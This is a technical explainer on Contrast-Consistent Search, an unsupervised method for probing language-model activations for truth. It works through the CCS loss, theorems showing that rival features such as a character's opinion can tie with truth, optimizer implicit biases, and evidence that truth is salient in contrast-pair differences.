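# Can salience or simplicity pick out the truth among equally consistent probes?

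## Why a consistency loss cannot single out truth

Interpretability research studies how neural networks work inside. One part of it, truth probing, tries to tell from a language model's internal state whether the model represents a given statement as true. The usual method is to train a small classifier on statements that people have labeled true or false. But people label some misconceptions as true, and they can't supply labels for questions beyond human ability. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a classifier that needs no labels and relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Across ten datasets, CCS answered an average of 71.2% of yes-no questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers.

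Burns and colleagues explained this success by supposing that truth satisfies consistency rules that few other features in a language model satisfy. Most of the later dispute is about that supposition. A very large number of features satisfy the rule that CCS uses, so consistency alone cannot explain which of them the training finds.

### From a film review to a contrast pair

When a language model reads a text, it computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, in each layer. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021 and one of the six that Burns and colleagues tested, each vector has 4,096 entries. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The weighted sum projects the activation onto one direction. Training the probe means choosing that direction, without changing the language model.

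To build a contrast pair from a film review that begins "Probably my all-time favorite movie", one asks whether the review is positive or negative and writes the question out twice, ending one text with "positive" and the other with "negative". We know that one text is true and the other false, even if we don't know which is which. The activations come from the last word of each text. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) inserted a sentence between the review and the answer giving a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is negative." They chose Alice's opinion at random and kept it the same in both texts of a pair, so it carries no information about the review.

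The two halves of a pair differ in an uninteresting way as well as an interesting one. One ends in "positive" and the other in "negative", whatever the review said. A probe that merely detected the last word would be useless, and it would also be perfectly consistent, since it would always give the two halves opposite scores. Burns and colleagues remove this difference by a step called normalization. Write $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ for the two halves of pair $i$, $\phi(x)$ for the activation, and $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ for the average activations of all the "positive" texts and all the "negative" texts. The normalized activations are

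$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-.$$

Suppose that along some direction the "positive" texts average 5 and the "negative" texts average −5, and that a true text reads 1 above its group's average and a false text 1 below. The raw readings are then 6 and 4 in one group and −4 and −6 in the other, so the last word affects them much more than truth does. After each group's average is subtracted, every true text reads 1 and every false text reads −1. These values are exact because half the reviews are positive. In an unbalanced set, the averages would include some of the difference between true and false texts, and subtracting them would remove it. Implementations differ in whether they rescale the result. Burns and colleagues did, but thought it less essential than the subtraction; Farquhar and colleagues divided by the standard deviation;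 Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, only subtracted the averages.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains that normalization subtracts the most prominent difference between the halves, and that CCS then relies on the tacit assumption that the next most prominent difference is knowledge. In a set of reviews that include Alice's remarks, that next difference might be something about Alice.

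### The loss and what each term is for

The probe assigns to each text the score

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b),$$

where $\theta$ is the vector of weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \underbrace{\left[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

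The consistency term is zero when the scores of the two halves add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe that gives 0.5 to every text also satisfies it, but does not distinguish between texts. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) described two ways a probe can reach this solution: its weights can shrink to zero, or its direction can be one along which the activations do not vary. The confidence term penalizes this solution by adding $0.5^2 = 0.25$ for every pair. It reaches zero only when one half of the pair gets a score of 0, and Burns and colleagues read it as a second law of logic, that every statement is either true or false. Schouten and Bloem found that it also pulls the probe towards directions of high variance. The confidence term would not be enough on its own either, since a probe that scored every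 text 0 would satisfy it.

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) provides a useful baseline. A probe that ignores its input and always outputs the same number $p$ has a loss of $p^2 + (2p-1)^2$, whose minimum is 0.2, at $p = 0.4$. Any probe with a loss well below 0.2 therefore uses some information from the texts.

To answer a question after training, one averages the two halves,

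$$\tilde p(q_i) = \tfrac12\left[p(x_i^+) + (1 - p(x_i^-))\right],$$

and takes the answer to be "positive" if the result exceeds 0.5. Since the loss is also silent on which end of the direction means "true", both Burns and colleagues and Canavan and colleagues chose the end that scored better against the correct answers.

This loss rules out probes that depend only on the question and not on the answer that follows. For example, a probe that detects whether a review mentions an actor would give both halves of a pair the same score, say 0.98, and the consistency term alone would be $0.96^2$, or about 0.92. A probe for Alice's opinion can pass, even though her sentence appears in both halves, because it can respond to whether the final word *agrees* with Alice. That agreement changes sign between the halves, as truth does.

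### Four reviews, two probes

Suppose there are four reviews and Alice is right about two of them. One probe assigns 0.98 to each completed text that is true and 0.02 to each that is false. The other assigns 0.98 to each text whose last word matches Alice's opinion and 0.02 to the rest. Each probe's cells in the table show its score for the text ending in "positive", followed by its score for the text ending in "negative".

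| Review | Actual sentiment | Alice's opinion | Truth probe | Alice probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | positive | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.98, 0.02 |
| 2 | positive | negative | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.98 |
| 3 | negative | positive | 0.02, 0.98 | 0.98, 0.02 |
| 4 | negative | negative | 0.02, 0.98 | 0.02, 0.98 |

In every row and for both probes, the two scores add up to one, so the consistency term is zero. The smaller score is always 0.02, so the confidence term is always 0.0004. Both probes therefore have an average loss of 0.0004. The truth probe classifies all four reviews correctly, while the Alice probe classifies two correctly, as expected from random guessing.

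Probes like these are loss-equivalent, which means they reach the same training loss but classify the questions differently. We can call Alice's opinion a rival feature, meaning any feature other than truth that satisfies the same consistency demand. Any pattern of answers can satisfy this demand. Four reviews allow sixteen patterns, and for each one we can fill in a column of 0.98s and 0.02s with a loss of 0.0004. Burns and colleagues trained on about 600 questions from most of their datasets, and 600 questions allow $2^{600}$ patterns, a number with 181 digits.

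### The two theorems

Farquhar and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind, turned this observation into two theorems. In plain words, their Theorem 1 is that for any way whatever of sorting the questions into two groups, there is a probe that sorts them in that way and has the lowest possible loss. In symbols, let $Q$ be the set of questions and let $h: Q \to \{0,1\}$ be an arbitrary function. Define a probe by

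$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i).$$

This probe has a loss of zero, and its averaged prediction is $\tilde p(q_i) = h(q_i)$.

The proof substitutes the definition into the loss. The consistency term becomes $[h(q_i) - (1 - (1 - h(q_i)))]^2 = [h(q_i) - h(q_i)]^2 = 0$. The confidence term becomes $\min\{h(q_i),\, 1 - h(q_i)\}^2$, which is 0 because $h(q_i)$ is either 0 or 1. The averaged prediction is $\tfrac12[h(q_i) + 1 - (1 - h(q_i))] = h(q_i)$. The argument holds for any $h$ with values 0 and 1. If $h$ is 1 for every question, the probe is the useless one that detects the last word, which is why CCS needs normalization.

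One might object that real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, because a sigmoid only approaches those values. Perhaps truth has some advantage among the imperfect probes that training actually produces? Theorem 2 closes this gap. Start from any probe $p$, with whatever loss it happens to have, and let $f_p$ be the classifier it yields. Choose any target classifier $g: Q \to \{0,1\}$. Wherever $f_p$ and $g$ disagree about a question, replace both scores for that question by one minus the score, and leave the other questions alone. The new probe has exactly the same loss as the old one and classifies the questions as $g$ does. Farquhar and colleagues write this with a continuous version of "exclusive or", $a \oplus b = (1-a)b + (1-b)a$:

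$$p'(x_i^{\pm}) = p(x_i^{\pm}) \oplus \left[f_p(q_i) \oplus g(q_i)\right] \;\Longrightarrow\; L_{\text{CCS}}(p') = L_{\text{CCS}}(p), \quad f_{p'} = g.$$

Theorem 2 requires a small repair to the loss. Suppose a probe scores the two halves of a pair 0.9 and 0.2. Flipping the probe, which replaces each score $p$ with $1-p$, gives 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term is 0.01 both times, since the sum is off from 1 by 0.1. The original confidence term falls from 0.04 to 0.01, because it depends only on how close the lower score is to 0. Farquhar and colleagues regarded this as an accidental bias and replaced the term with $\min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-),\, 1-p(x_i^+),\, 1-p(x_i^-)\}^2$, which is 0.01 before and after the flip. Schouten and Bloem also used the repaired version. It would be odd to defend CCS by appealing to the original loss, since its asymmetry favors low scores regardless of truth.

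These theorems show a deeper problem for CCS than ordinary underdetermination. Any classifier trained on finitely many labels could in principle do anything on new examples, and machine learning works regardless, but the labels at least fix the answers on the training questions. The CCS loss does not fix the answers even on the questions it was computed from. In the example above, labels for the four reviews would cut the sixteen patterns down to one, while the CCS loss leaves all sixteen possible.

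### What the theorems leave open

Farquhar and colleagues said explicitly that they had proved only that such probes exist. Their theorems allow a probe to be any function of the text. A linear probe is much more limited and may be unable to express a given rival. Even if it can, training may not find that rival.

The limit is often weak on the training questions. A linear probe has one weight for each dimension of the activations, and Schouten and Bloem pointed out that there can easily be fewer samples than dimensions. In that case, the weights can generally produce any pattern of confident, opposite scores on the training pairs, except one that gives every question the same answer, which normalization excludes. Six hundred questions in a single wording make 1,200 texts, while GPT-J's activations have 4,096 dimensions. Burns and colleagues pooled about nine wordings per dataset in their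 main runs, which brings the number of texts above the number of dimensions and removes much of this freedom.

Roger's measurements fit this. On GPT-J and on UnifiedQA, a model trained for question answering, CCS probes were often inconsistent on questions outside the training set, and their loss there was sometimes above 0.2, worse than the constant guess. They frequently rated both halves of a pair true, or both false, yet their answers were still mostly right. Their accuracy on new questions can hardly have come from finding something that behaves like a probability of truth.

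To classify *new* questions by Alice's opinion, a linear probe needs more than spare weights. The model must represent agreement with Alice along some direction. A simplified picture makes the requirement clear. Let $\ell$ be +1 in the "positive" half of a pair and −1 in the "negative" half; let $s$ be +1 or −1 according to the review's actual sentiment, and $a$ likewise according to Alice's opinion. Suppose that the activation is a sum of five parts, each with its own direction:

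$$\phi(x) = \ell\, u + s\, v + a\, w + \ell s\, t + \ell a\, r.$$

If the dataset is balanced, subtracting the averages removes $\ell u$. The parts $s v$ and $a w$ are identical in both halves, so a consistent probe must give them no weight. That leaves $\ell s\, t$, whose coefficient is positive when the last word matches the review, and $\ell a\, r$, whose coefficient is positive when the last word matches Alice. The direction $t$ represents truth and $r$ represents the rival. If the model had no direction $r$, no linear probe could track Alice across new reviews, and the theorems would pose no problem in her case.

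There is no guarantee that $r$ exists, because a model can represent two features along two directions without giving their combination a direction of its own. But Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, reported experiments in which models often did represent such combinations linearly. Truth may also lack a direction, since, as one comment on Marks's post observed, truth in a contrast pair is itself a combination of the answer word with the content of the question. The hope behind CCS must be that there is a special reason for models to compute this combination. Farquhar and colleagues found that linear probes trained with CCS can track inserted words and opinions, so CCS can find at least some rivals. They cautioned that a probe that seems to follow Alice's opinion may only be detecting whether the same word occurs twice, although the two are equivalent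 in the formula above.

Roger also looked for ties on ordinary datasets without Alice. He ran CCS repeatedly, forcing each new direction to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, until he had twenty. Accuracy declined only slightly. On UnifiedQA, the first repetition lowered it from 92% to 91%. Since mixtures of these directions often work too, he estimated that choosing among them would take at least 20 more bits of information. This is weaker evidence against CCS than it may seem, because directions that mostly give right answers don't compete with truth as Alice does. It still counts against the idea that consistency narrows the search to a single direction.

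### What could break the tie

If a CCS probe does find the truth, it must be because of a preference that is not in the loss. Farquhar and colleagues attributed this preference to inductive biases, a learning procedure's built-in leanings towards some solutions over others, and noted that these might depend on the prompt, the training algorithm or the model. They saw no robust argument that any of these biases would favour knowledge. People who trust such probes can appeal to at least four different preferences, which are easy to confuse.

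One is variance in the activations. A feature's salience is how strongly it shows in the activations on a given dataset, and researchers usually measure it by the variance along the feature's direction. If Alice calls every review positive, then $a$ is always +1, the part $\ell a\, r$ behaves just like the last word, and subtracting the averages deletes it. If she calls half of them positive at random, the same part has its full spread. The model is identical in both cases, so salience depends partly on the prompt distribution, meaning the questions and wording used to collect the activations.

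How easily a probe is learned depends on the route training takes. Burns and colleagues started from a random direction, adjusted it for 1,000 rounds, did this ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. Keeping the lowest loss cannot distinguish between probes whose losses are equal. Which of those probes training finds depends on where the search began and which solutions are nearby.

A preference for small weights is one kind of simplicity prior. Other kinds favour hypotheses with shorter descriptions or less computation. Schouten and Bloem noted that multiplying all the weights of a linear probe by the same positive number changes its confidence but not its accuracy. Weight size does matter when comparing different directions. To give a score of 0.98, the probe needs a weighted sum of about 3.9. If true and false texts sit at +1 and −1 along the truth direction, that requires a weight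 of 3.9. If texts that agree and disagree with Alice sit at +3 and −3 along another direction, a weight of 1.3 is enough. A penalty on large weights would then favour the Alice direction, as would a preference for high variance.

Choosing the classifier with the shortest description can give a different result. Almost all of the $2^{600}$ classifiers that the theorems allow are arbitrary lists that take about 600 bits to write down. "Whether the review is positive" is far shorter, so a preference for brevity rules out nearly every rival. It does not rule out "whether Alice thinks the review is positive", which is only a few words longer. If simplicity is measured in computing steps instead of words, Alice's opinion may even be simpler, since it is stated in the text and the sentiment of a review often takes some inference.

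## How training chooses among the tied probes

Training searches only among linear probes with finite weights, and among these, the probes for truth and for its rivals rarely have exactly equal losses. Which probe a training run finds depends on the scale of each feature in the activations, the random starting point and the algorithm that adjusts the weights.

### Finite weights break the tie

The logit, written $z$, is the weighted sum that enters the sigmoid. Suppose a probe gives the two halves of a pair exactly opposite logits, $z$ and $-z$. Their scores then add up to one, the consistency term is zero, and the smaller of the two scores is $\sigma(-|z|)$. The loss for the pair is

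$$L = \sigma(-|z|)^2.$$

A sigmoid never reaches 0, so this loss is above zero for every finite logit. The second theorem of Farquhar and colleagues covers such imperfect scores, but not the size of the weights needed to produce them. A linear probe may need much larger weights to produce the same scores along one direction than along another.

In the earlier example, texts sit at ±1 along the truth direction and at ±3 along Alice's. We can call these distances, 1 and 3, the features' scales. If both probes have weights of length 1, the truth probe has logits of ±1 and a loss of $\sigma(-1)^2$, or about 0.072, while the Alice probe has logits of ±3 and a much lower loss of about 0.002. With weights five times as long, the losses are about 0.00004 and $10^{-13}$. The difference between them is now nearly zero, though their ratio has grown. For weights of equal length, the probes tie exactly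 only in the limit of infinitely large weights, where both losses are zero.

Trained probes can stay far from that limit. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) trained one CCS probe on the decoder of UnifiedQA, the part of the model that writes the answer. On a set of yes-no reading questions, the probe's scores clustered around 0.5, yet it answered 97.8% of the questions correctly. A probe on the encoder, which reads the question, gave more confident scores but was right 52.3% of the time.

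### Two features and a random start

Training may not find the rival even when the rival has a lower loss. Gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and it can settle on a solution that isn't the best one. The derivation below, which is not a published result, uses a toy model to work out how often this happens.

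For small logits, $\sigma(-|z|)$ is about $\tfrac12 - |z|/4$, and squaring this gives

$$L \approx \tfrac14 - \tfrac14|z|.$$

Early training therefore increases the average of $|z|$ over the pairs. This is close to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most. For centered data, that is the direction with the largest average of $z^2$.

Let the activations contain two features. Truth takes the values +1 and −1 with scale $a$, and the rival takes the values +1 and −1 with scale $b$. (The probe has no constant term here, so the letter $b$ is free.) The two are independent, as when Alice is right half the time. If the probe puts weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ on the two directions, truth contributes $T = a\theta_1$ to the logit and the rival contributes $R = b\theta_2$, each with a plus or minus sign. In half of the pairs the contributions add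 up, and in the other half they partly cancel. The average is

$$\text{mean of } |z| = \tfrac12\big(|T| + |R|\big) + \tfrac12\big||T| - |R|\big| = \max\big(|T|, |R|\big).$$

With contributions of 2 and 1, for example, $|z|$ is 3 in half of the pairs and 1 in the other half, which averages 2. Slightly changing the smaller contribution doesn't change this average, so gradient descent enlarges the larger contribution and at first leaves the smaller one alone. Later, the smaller contribution shrinks because the loss curve $\sigma(-|z|)^2$ flattens as $|z|$ grows. The smaller contribution therefore raises the loss on pairs where the two partly cancel by more than it lowers the loss on the others. As a result, whichever feature contributes more at the start does so throughout training.

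Truth leads at the start if $a|\theta_1| > b|\theta_2|$. When the starting direction is random, all angles between the two axes are equally likely, and the probability is

$$P(\text{truth}) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{a}{b}.$$

The chance that training finds the truth probe is 50% when the scales are equal, about 30% when the rival's scale is twice that of truth, and about 20% when it is three times as large. PCA involves no chance and returns the rival whenever the rival's scale is larger ($b > a$). This difference may be one reason Farquhar and colleagues sometimes saw CCS probes on Chinchilla-70B split between two features depending on the random seed, while PCA varied less.

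The rival also grows faster once it leads. A feature's scale affects both the gradient on its weight and the contribution that the weight makes, so early in training the leading logit grows in proportion to the square of the scale. Tripling the scale makes it grow nine times as fast. Ordinary least-squares regression behaves similarly. With a step size of 0.01, each step of gradient descent removes 9% of the remaining error along a direction with variance 9, but only 1% along a direction with variance 1. After 100 steps, less than 0.01% of the error remains along the first direction and 37% along the second.

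### Keeping the best of ten runs

In the toy model, keeping the lowest-loss run of ten, as Burns and colleagues did, nearly eliminates the truth probe, even though it may seem to guard against unlucky starts. After equally long training, the loss is roughly proportional to one over the square of the scale, so with $b = 3a$, a run that found the rival has about one-ninth the loss of a run that found truth. The procedure therefore keeps a truth probe only if all ten runs find truth, which has a probability of $0.205^{10}$, or about one in eight million.

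If truth has three times the scale of the rival, the same procedure keeps the truth probe almost every time. Choosing by loss therefore makes a feature with a moderate advantage in scale almost certain to be selected, whether or not that feature is truth. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, also chooses among CCS restarts by their unsupervised loss. Farquhar and colleagues instead reported all 50 of their random starts, because they wanted to know how robust the method was.

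The 20% figure also depends on Alice being right only half the time. Real rivals, such as the opinion of a reasonably well-informed person, usually agree with the truth more often. Suppose Alice is right about three-quarters of the reviews. If truth leads at the start, the average of $|z|$ is then $|T|$ plus half of the rival's contribution (counted as positive when it points the same way as truth's), so training increases both. With $b = 3a$, the rival's contribution grows 4.5 times as fast as truth's and soon overtakes it. If the starting weights are small, almost every run then ends with a probe that follows Alice. That probe would be 75% accurate, above the average that Burns and colleagues reported for CCS, so its accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

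### Rescaling the activations restores the tie

Suppose we divide the activations by 3 along Alice's direction and leave the rest unchanged. Both features now have scale 1, and both probes have a loss of 0.072 at weight length 1, so choosing the lowest loss favors neither. Training from a random start finds truth half the time. The language model hasn't changed, and a linear probe can express the same classifiers by tripling a weight to undo the division, so the rival's advantage came entirely from the units in which we measured its direction.

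The usual normalization doesn't remove this advantage. Burns and colleagues divided all the activations by one common number, which preserves the ratio of 3 to 1. Farquhar and colleagues divided each entry of the activation vector by its own standard deviation, which can also preserve it. Suppose the vector has two entries, with Alice's feature along the direction $(1, 1)$ and truth along $(1, -1)$. Each entry then has a variance of $(9 + 1)/2 = 5$. Dividing both entries by $\sqrt5$ gives each a variance of 1, but Alice's direction still has three times the scale of the truth direction.

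Making all directions equal requires whitening the activations, which means applying a linear transformation that gives every direction a variance of 1. This removes the preference for prominent features but does not add a preference for truth. It also enlarges directions that contain little except noise, and some of those will satisfy the consistency requirement on the training pairs by chance.

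### What the optimizer adds

A training algorithm can prefer some solutions over others even when its loss function does not include that preference. Researchers call this an implicit bias. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) contains the best-known result, which concerns linear classifiers trained on labeled examples. When one straight boundary separates the two classes perfectly, many others usually do too, and each can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero if its weights grow large enough. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent nevertheless converges from any starting point to the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples.

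The proof relies on the exponential tail of the loss. An example with a logit of 5 contributes about $e^5$, or 150, times as much to the next step as one with a logit of 10. As the weights grow, almost all of the gradient therefore comes from the examples nearest the boundary, and these examples increasingly determine the probe's direction.

This theorem assumes labeled data, so it does not apply directly to CCS. But the CCS loss for an opposed pair has a similar tail, roughly $e^{-2|z|}$. Once a CCS probe has settled on one way of sorting the pairs, its own answers serve as labels, and gradient descent would presumably move towards the widest margin for that sorting. In the two-feature model, the widest-margin truth probe puts no weight on the rival, which agrees with the shrinking of the smaller contribution. The theorem does not explain which sorting a CCS probe settles on, because in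 Soudry and colleagues' setting the labels determine the sorting. In CCS, the random start determines it, and picking the lowest-loss run then favors the sorting with the wider margin.

Training also converges very slowly to the maximum-margin direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes the weights late in training as continuing to grow while their direction slowly rotates. Soudry and colleagues showed that the distance to the final direction typically shrinks only as $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps. At that rate, the distance left after 1,000 steps would halve only after about a million. CCS probes usually train for 1,000 rounds, so they may stop well short of the limit.

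Burns and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues and *OpenHalDet* all trained CCS with AdamW, a variant of the Adam algorithm, rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have recently been, so that all weights move at similar speeds. AdamW can also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay. At Burns and colleagues' learning rate, the default decay would shrink a weight by only about 10% over 1,000 steps if nothing else changed it, but Roger found that removing the decay made the loss on new questions much worse and accuracy somewhat lower. Farquhar and colleagues set the decay to zero.

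Soudry and colleagues warned that Adam would change the implicit bias. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that, on labeled, separable data, Adam converges to the maximum margin as measured with the max-norm, the size of the largest single weight, instead of the length of the whole weight vector. But *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) gives examples in which Adam converges to the ordinary maximum margin when it sees one example at a time. Farquhar and colleagues trained on all examples at once, as in the 2024 proof.

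The constant that prevents division by zero in Adam's formula also affects which solution training reaches. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, showed that when this constant is small, a classifier first comes close to the best max-norm margin and approaches the ordinary maximum margin only much later. Their theorems assume labeled data and step sizes that shrink over time, so they do not establish what a CCS probe does in 1,000 rounds. If they apply to CCS at all, they suggest that the probe is still in the max-norm phase at that point.

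The max-norm can give the advantage to the feature with less variance. Suppose that no weight may exceed 1 in absolute value, that truth has scale 1 and is spread evenly over 4,096 entries, and that a rival of scale 3 occupies a single entry. Each entry of the truth direction is then $1/64$ in absolute value. Weights of ±1 with matching signs give truth a logit of $4096/64 = 64$, while the rival's logit cannot exceed 3. Truth therefore has a much wider margin, although its variance is one-ninth of the rival's. If the two features occupy about equally many entries, the larger scale is an advantage again. AdamW's preference therefore only approximately follows variance, and the 20% in the toy model is an illustration, not an estimate for real CCS runs.

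### Removing each term of the loss

Schouten and Bloem measured how much the preference for variance matters in Llama-2-7b, an open language model from 2023. They trained probes on layer 16, with 30 random starts per dataset. For five datasets on which CCS worked well, they repeated the training with only one of the two loss terms. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence term only | Consistency term only | Consistency term only, with both safeguards |
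|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 | 59 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 | 74 |
| Cities | 99 | 98 | 70 | 67 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 | 64 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 | 58 |

Removing the consistency term lowers average accuracy over the five datasets from 95.6% to 93.8%, while removing the confidence term lowers it to 65.4%. The 65.4% may overstate what the consistency term achieves alone, because untrained probes can score well above 50% when the evaluation picks whichever end of each direction gives higher accuracy. Roger found that random probes averaged 75% on some easy datasets with other models.

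The confidence term must do more than exclude the trivial solution of scoring every text 0.5. Schouten and Bloem used the safeguards in the last column to block both routes to that solution in the consistency-only probes. They fixed the length of the weight vector at 1 and removed all directions along which the training activations did not vary. Accuracy did not come near that of CCS with either change or both.

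To check whether the term's pull towards high variance could explain this, they measured how much each learned direction overlapped with the top principal components, the directions of greatest variance. On IMDB, directions trained with the consistency term alone had almost no overlap with these components, and adding the confidence term increased it. With the confidence term alone, the average cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.016.

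By itself, the consistency term tends to favor directions along which the activations barely vary, because scores that are all close to 0.5 nearly satisfy it. Schouten and Bloem concluded that the right criterion for a probe is relative contrast consistency, meaning how far the two halves cancel along a direction compared with the total variance along it. The confidence term only approximates this, since it favors high variance even when the contrast is less prominent.

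The confidence term works well alone even though it doesn't require the two halves of a contrast pair to have opposite scores. A probe that detects whether a review mentions an actor could satisfy it just as easily. The high accuracies suggest that in these five datasets few such features had more variance than truth. Schouten and Bloem attribute this to the data. The halves of a pair differ in little besides truth, so the feature that distinguishes them is often among the first principal components, especially in activations from the answer word. They ran this test only on datasets where CCS already succeeded, so it couldn't show how often a rival feature has more variance than truth.

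### When the two halves do not cancel exactly

The toy model assumed that both features give the halves exactly opposite readings. Real features do so only approximately, and the consistency term then has more influence than the model suggests. Fry and colleagues described the balance with two quantities. For a given direction, $\sigma_d^2$ is the average squared difference between the readings of the two halves, and $\sigma_m^2$ is the average squared sum. If the sums are much larger than the differences, both halves of a pair end up on the same flat part of the sigmoid and get nearly equal scores. A CCS probe should therefore look for large differences but avoid large sums. To test this, Fry and colleagues trained probes with weights of length 1 on the loss

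$$L_{\text{MD}} = -(1-\lambda)\,\sigma_d^2 + \lambda\,\sigma_m^2,$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. At $\lambda = 0$, this is essentially PCA on the differences. They then searched for the value of $\lambda$ that gave directions most similar to those of CCS. It was between 0.90 and 0.99 for every dataset and model, so avoiding large sums counted at least nine times as much as seeking large differences. The resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with CCS directions, while those from PCA had only 0.17. (CCS directions from different random starts had an average similarity of 0.78 with each other.)

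This limits the comparison with PCA. Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, pointed out that PCA on the differences implicitly includes both confidence and consistency. If $X$ and $Y$ are the centered readings of the two halves, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = \underbrace{E[X^2] + E[Y^2]}_{\text{confidence}} - \underbrace{2E[XY]}_{\text{consistency}}.$$

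But PCA fixes the balance between these parts, so it can rank a direction with very large readings first even if that direction's halves cancel poorly. Experiments by Fry and colleagues suggest that CCS rejects more of these directions and selects for high variance mainly among the rest.

The two methods can still give similar answers when their directions differ. As Fry and colleagues noted, a CCS probe's answer to a question depends only on which half of the pair has the higher logit, and many directions can put the halves in the same order. On IMDB reviews with UnifiedQA's encoder, PCA and CCS both answered about 92% of the questions correctly, although the average cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.29.

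## The case that truth stands out in the activations

People who expect CCS to find truth can accept that many other features would also achieve a low loss. They argue that truth usually creates a bigger difference between the activations for the two halves of a contrast pair than any other such feature does, so a method that favors high variance will tend to find it.

Language models learn by predicting text, and false statements tend to appear near other false statements. A model that represents whether a passage is accurate can therefore predict the rest of it better, which is why Burns and colleagues expected training to produce such a representation. Networks also often represent useful features as directions in their activations. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites earlier work that found directions for concepts as different as basketball and West Africa.

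The rest of the argument depends on the contrast pair. In the simplified picture of the film reviews, the activation was a sum of five parts. If we subtract the normalized activation of the "negative" half from that of the "positive" half, everything that the halves share cancels:

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = 2s_i\,t + 2a_i\,r.$$

The review's length, its subject and its mention of an actor disappear. If the text doesn't include Alice's opinion, only $2s_i\,t$ remains, where $t$ is the truth direction. Burns and colleagues described the two halves as "qualitatively almost identical except that one is true and the other is false". Real differences contain more, because the answer word can interact with many properties of a review, but the argument only requires truth to be the largest of these interactions.

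The point about prediction doesn't favor truth over its rivals, since representing Alice's opinion also helps a model predict what she writes next. The case for salience therefore rests mainly on the similarity of the two halves.

### Finding truth without the CCS loss

To test whether truth is salient, Burns and colleagues dropped the CCS loss and simply sorted the differences into two groups. One method projects each difference onto the top principal component and checks whether the result is above or below zero. The other, bimodal salience search, looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters. If $z$ is the reading of a difference along a direction $\theta$, the search minimizes

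$$L(\theta) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(z \mid z<0) + \mathrm{Var}(z \mid z\ge 0)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}.$$

Readings that are always exactly +1 or −1 have a loss of 0, while a bell curve centered on zero has a loss of about 0.73. Tripling all the readings doesn't change the loss, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by nine. Burns and colleagues wanted this property because a network could shrink one direction and compensate in the next layer without changing its behavior. In the earlier example, Alice's direction would also have a loss of 0, so this search, like whitening, removes only that direction's advantage in scale.

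The tests covered six models and ten datasets, including product reviews, news topics, story endings, reading questions and everyday physical reasoning. The table gives the average accuracy in percent over all datasets and wordings. The last column gives the accuracy of a probe trained with correct labels, which Burns and colleagues treated as a ceiling.

| Model | Model's own calibrated answers | CCS | Top component | Bimodal search | Labeled probe |
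|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 63.6 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 61.9 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 67.4 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 80.0 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 83.7 |

The averages leave out the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. In T0, the top component was 65.3% accurate, while bimodal search reached 79.0% and a labeled probe 90.5%. A model can therefore represent truth well along a direction other than the one of greatest variance.

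On average, both clustering methods come within about one point of CCS, which is good evidence that truth is often prominent in the differences. But they fall more than 13 points short of the labeled probe, so they miss much of the available information. Among the five models in the table, the top component falls furthest short in GPT-J, by 17 points. GPT-J is the only one of the six models that reads and writes text strictly from left to right, as most later language models do.

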